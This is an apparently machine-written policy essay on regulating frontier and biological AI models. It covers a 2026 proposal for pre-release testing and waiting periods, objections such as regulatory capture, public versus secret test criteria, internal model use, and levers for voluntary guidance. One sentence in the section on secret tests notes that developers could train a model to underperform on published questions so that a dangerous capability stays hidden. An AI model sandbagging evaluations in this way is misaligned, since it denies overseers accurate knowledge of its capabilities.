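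In November 2026, Amodei made the most far-reaching proposal, a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside each company with much the same access as its employees. He would also make companies wait before using a new model to help develop the next one. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) puts the wait at 60 to 90 days and reports that he suggested letting the government block training or releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he had already asked in June for mandatory tests for risks that included biological weapons.

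The power to block training would let a government act before the weights of a dangerous model exist. Officials would presumably have to rely on tests of the model's predecessor and of partly trained versions. They could easily block a safe model or allow a dangerous one, so the power would be most defensible when the predecessor had already come close to a threshold and the company couldn't show that its safeguards or security would be adequate for a stronger model.

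Amodei wrote his plan for frontier companies, so it would do little about a small biological model at a university. Its future is also uncertain. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic, although *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. They could pass a bill but might get little support from the White House, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Lotz reports that Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

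### Objections to binding rules

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. Anthropic already employs lawyers and testers, so a compulsory test might add little to its costs but keep a start-up out of the market. Support from other leading companies doesn't rebut this objection, because they would benefit too.

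A better answer is to exempt small companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, suggests regulating the large businesses that develop the most powerful models, much as the United States regulates banks and insurers, instead of regulating individual models. Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait would also burden the leading companies most. Sacks's own approach has a similar weakness, because if developers decide on safety, the companies he accuses of trying to write the rules will write them anyway. His warning is more useful for details such as who licenses the auditors and who pays them.

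Rules that applied only to large businesses would exempt university laboratories, but they would also miss most biological models. Rules that included universities could create too much paperwork for small research groups. The burden would depend mainly on how many models the rules covered. Epoch AI's count suggests that developers release around 600 biological and frontier language models a year. If one in 50 needed a full review, and each review took two weeks, a single team could review a year's releases in under six months. If every model needed one, the same team would take about 23 years. The Johns Hopkins centre would further reduce the work for laboratories by having the government or a third party supply ready-made tests.

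The shortage of expertise in government is harder to fix. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a framework in which CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. How well such a rule works depends on the agency's staff and equipment. Outside evaluators could do some of the work, and developers could pay for it through a fee to the agency, so that they couldn't choose a lenient tester. The rule could also treat types of release differently, allowing a developer to offer a hosted model after a missed deadline but not to publish its weights.

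Strict rules might also drive developers abroad. Bloomfield and colleagues looked at where the researchers behind 59 publications on biological models worked. Their results suggest that rules in a few countries could cover much of the field.

| Group of publications or models | Share |
|---|---|
| Publications with an author in the United States | 58% |
| Publications with an author in the United States, the United Kingdom, China or Germany | 83% |
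| The 20 models that used the most computing power, with an author in the United States | 18 of 20 |

These figures date from 2024, and the most dangerous tools aren't always the largest. Developers in 76 countries now build biological tools, so a determined group could find somewhere with no rules. But few university scientists would move to another country to avoid a two-week review, and a company that moved would still want American and European customers. A government can apply its rules to anyone who sells in its market, as the EU does. Bloomfield and colleagues want countries to agree on common standards, but think the countries with the most advanced AI should put effective testing first, even if their rules then differ.

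The most serious objection to giving an agency the power to block models is that a president could misuse that power to punish a company that had criticised the government or to help a rival. The orders of June 2026, which took Anthropic's models offline and limited OpenAI's release, made this fear more concrete. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation considered his improvised crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed.

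But the government issued those orders without any new law on AI. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that a standing government veto over models is "already the status quo". A law could narrow that power by specifying the grounds for using it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls for a fair and clearly defined procedure to prohibit, restrict or pause a model in the most serious cases. At a minimum, the agency should have to give written reasons and the developer should be able to appeal to a court within days, though neither right would help much if the criteria were secret.

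### Should the tests and criteria be public?

There are good reasons to keep some tests secret. A detailed biology test shows an attacker which steps experts consider difficult, and its answer key may explain how to do them. Developers could also train a model to do badly on published questions, which would hide a dangerous capability.

Secret criteria cause different problems. A developer can't prepare for a threshold it hasn't seen, a university may not know the rule applies to it, and a company that fails can't show that the test was faulty. Outside scientists can't find mistakes in the criteria either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening EO 14409’s Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment* notes that under the 2026 executive order on cyber capabilities, agencies assess models and choose "trusted partners" internally. It recommends independent assessment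 and published criteria for choosing the partners. With published criteria, a hospital software firm that the government had turned down could at least find out why.

Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes a compromise in which the government keeps the tests classified but publishes a simple screen, based on computing power or capability, so developers know whether they face a review. Export controls on computer chips already work this way, with public limits on figures such as processor speed.

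In biology, the screen could cover any model that was trained on new experimental data on viruses that might cause a pandemic, or whose purpose falls within one of the published categories of dangerous capability. These criteria would give attackers almost no new information, since US policy on pathogen research has listed similar categories for years. It would be acceptable for the screen to be too broad, because a model that met it would only have to be tested.

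The methods and results can often be public even when the questions aren't. ABLE, which tested AI agents using biological tools, reported its scores without naming the virus. Financial auditors similarly read a company's confidential accounts and publish only their opinion. A developer that disputed a result could examine the questions under supervision, or ask a second evaluator to repeat the test. If the two evaluators disagreed, the agency would learn that the test was less reliable than it had thought.

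### Models that nobody releases

A rule that applies only after a model is released doesn't cover a developer that uses a dangerous model privately. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, an analysis for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must also cover risky internal uses of advanced models. Employees may have a version without filters, and one of them could misuse it or let somebody steal it. Withholding a model can even make outsiders less watchful, because they don't know it exists.

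IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* says that three regulatory frameworks require frontier developers to plan for the risks of using models internally and to report on their safeguards. It offers one report format to satisfy all three. Amodei's proposed waiting period would also cover internal use, since it would restrict what a company may do with a model it might never sell.

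A university research group might share a model's weights with collaborators in several countries a year before publishing anything, so a rule that applied only from publication would miss that sharing. A rule could instead apply from when the developer learns that the model has a dangerous capability or when the weights first leave its organisation, whichever is sooner.

### How to make voluntary guidance effective

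Many governments will probably start with voluntary guidance. Developers are more likely to follow it if they would lose money, customers or publications by ignoring it, and each of these pressures affects different developers.

| Pressure | Companies | Universities | Developers abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding terms | Weak, unless investors insist | Strong | Strong where an international funder pays |
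| Government purchasing | Strong for companies that sell to the government | Weak | Limited to those that sell to that government |
| Liability | Strong for moderate harms, weaker for a pandemic | Moderate | Weak |
| Journals | Weak | Strong | Strong for academics |
| Insurers | Moderate | Weak | Varies by country |

Funders have the most influence over universities. A grant could require a risk assessment before training begins and a test before the scientists publish the weights. Under the US policy on pathogen research, institutions can lose federal funding, but the policy exempts most purely computational work, so agencies would need separate terms for AI models. Grants also have to cover the extra work, or laboratories will treat the assessment as paperwork to rush through. INHR recommends financial or other incentives for developing safety measures, especially for academic laboratories.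 It also wants governments to encourage investors to make safety training a condition of funding AI start-ups.

SecureBio would use government purchasing to put pressure on developers. This suits general-purpose models, which many agencies buy, but would have little effect on a free protein model. Large customers such as drug companies and hospital groups could copy the government's terms, which would also put pressure on developers with no public contracts.

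Proposals differ on liability. SecureBio wants a safe harbour for developers that test early and deal with what they find. The framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined has no blanket safe harbour and relies on liability for severe harms as a backstop, which the institute calls the hardest part to specify. The two approaches differ less than they seem to. A narrow safe harbour could protect a developer that followed the guideline from negligence claims over the risks it tested for, but not a developer that hid a result or skipped a safeguard. Even without a safe harbour, a court could use the guideline as evidence of what a careful developer would have done.

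Liability is least effective against the worst outcomes. An AI-assisted pandemic could do trillions of dollars of damage, far more than any company could pay, and investigators might never prove which model the attackers used. Insurance is also least effective there. Insurers could charge less to cover a tested model, much as cyber insurers ask about a customer's security before covering it, but they have no record of claims for AI-assisted pandemics and might exclude them.

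Journals can influence scientists in almost every country. An editor could ask for proof of a risk assessment before publishing a paper that releases the weights of a model in a sensitive category, and could accept managed access instead of open release, as *Science* did for Microsoft's study of DNA screening. But scientists often post a draft and the weights online months before submitting to a journal, so the editor's request may come too late. A funder can ask for the same proof at the start of a project.

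None of this would affect a foreign company that gives its weights away, sells nothing abroad and takes no international grants. Only its own government can regulate it. Governments could make such regulation more likely by sharing tests and agreeing on the most dangerous categories, even if they agree on little else. INHR suggests that each country name one agency as its contact point for other governments on these risks.

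### Which duties need a law?

INHR asks governments to consider mandates where competition stops companies from adopting good safety practices voluntarily. This test is useful for separating duties that can be left to voluntary guidance from those that need to be binding. A company loses little by running a better filter or publishing clearer criteria for access, but it may lose a lot by holding back a model for three months while its rivals sell theirs. Each company has a reason to wait only if it expects the others to wait too, and a law can give them that assurance.

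Legislators should also consider whether a mistake can be undone. If guidance on a hosted model turns out to be wrong, officials can still correct it, but a correction comes too late for a model whose weights are already public.

The case for a binding rule is therefore strongest for the few models that meet a public screen for dangerous capabilities. Before publishing the weights of such a model, its developer should have to arrange an independent test, tell the agency the result, and wait for the agency's decision, which would be due by a fixed date. If the developer hosts the model instead, it could usually decide for itself, as long as an outside evaluator had checked its tests and the agency could step in under a published procedure. For developers of all other models, the guidance would be only advisory.

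Congress may take years to pass such a rule, but research funders could apply most of it to university laboratories in their next round of grants.
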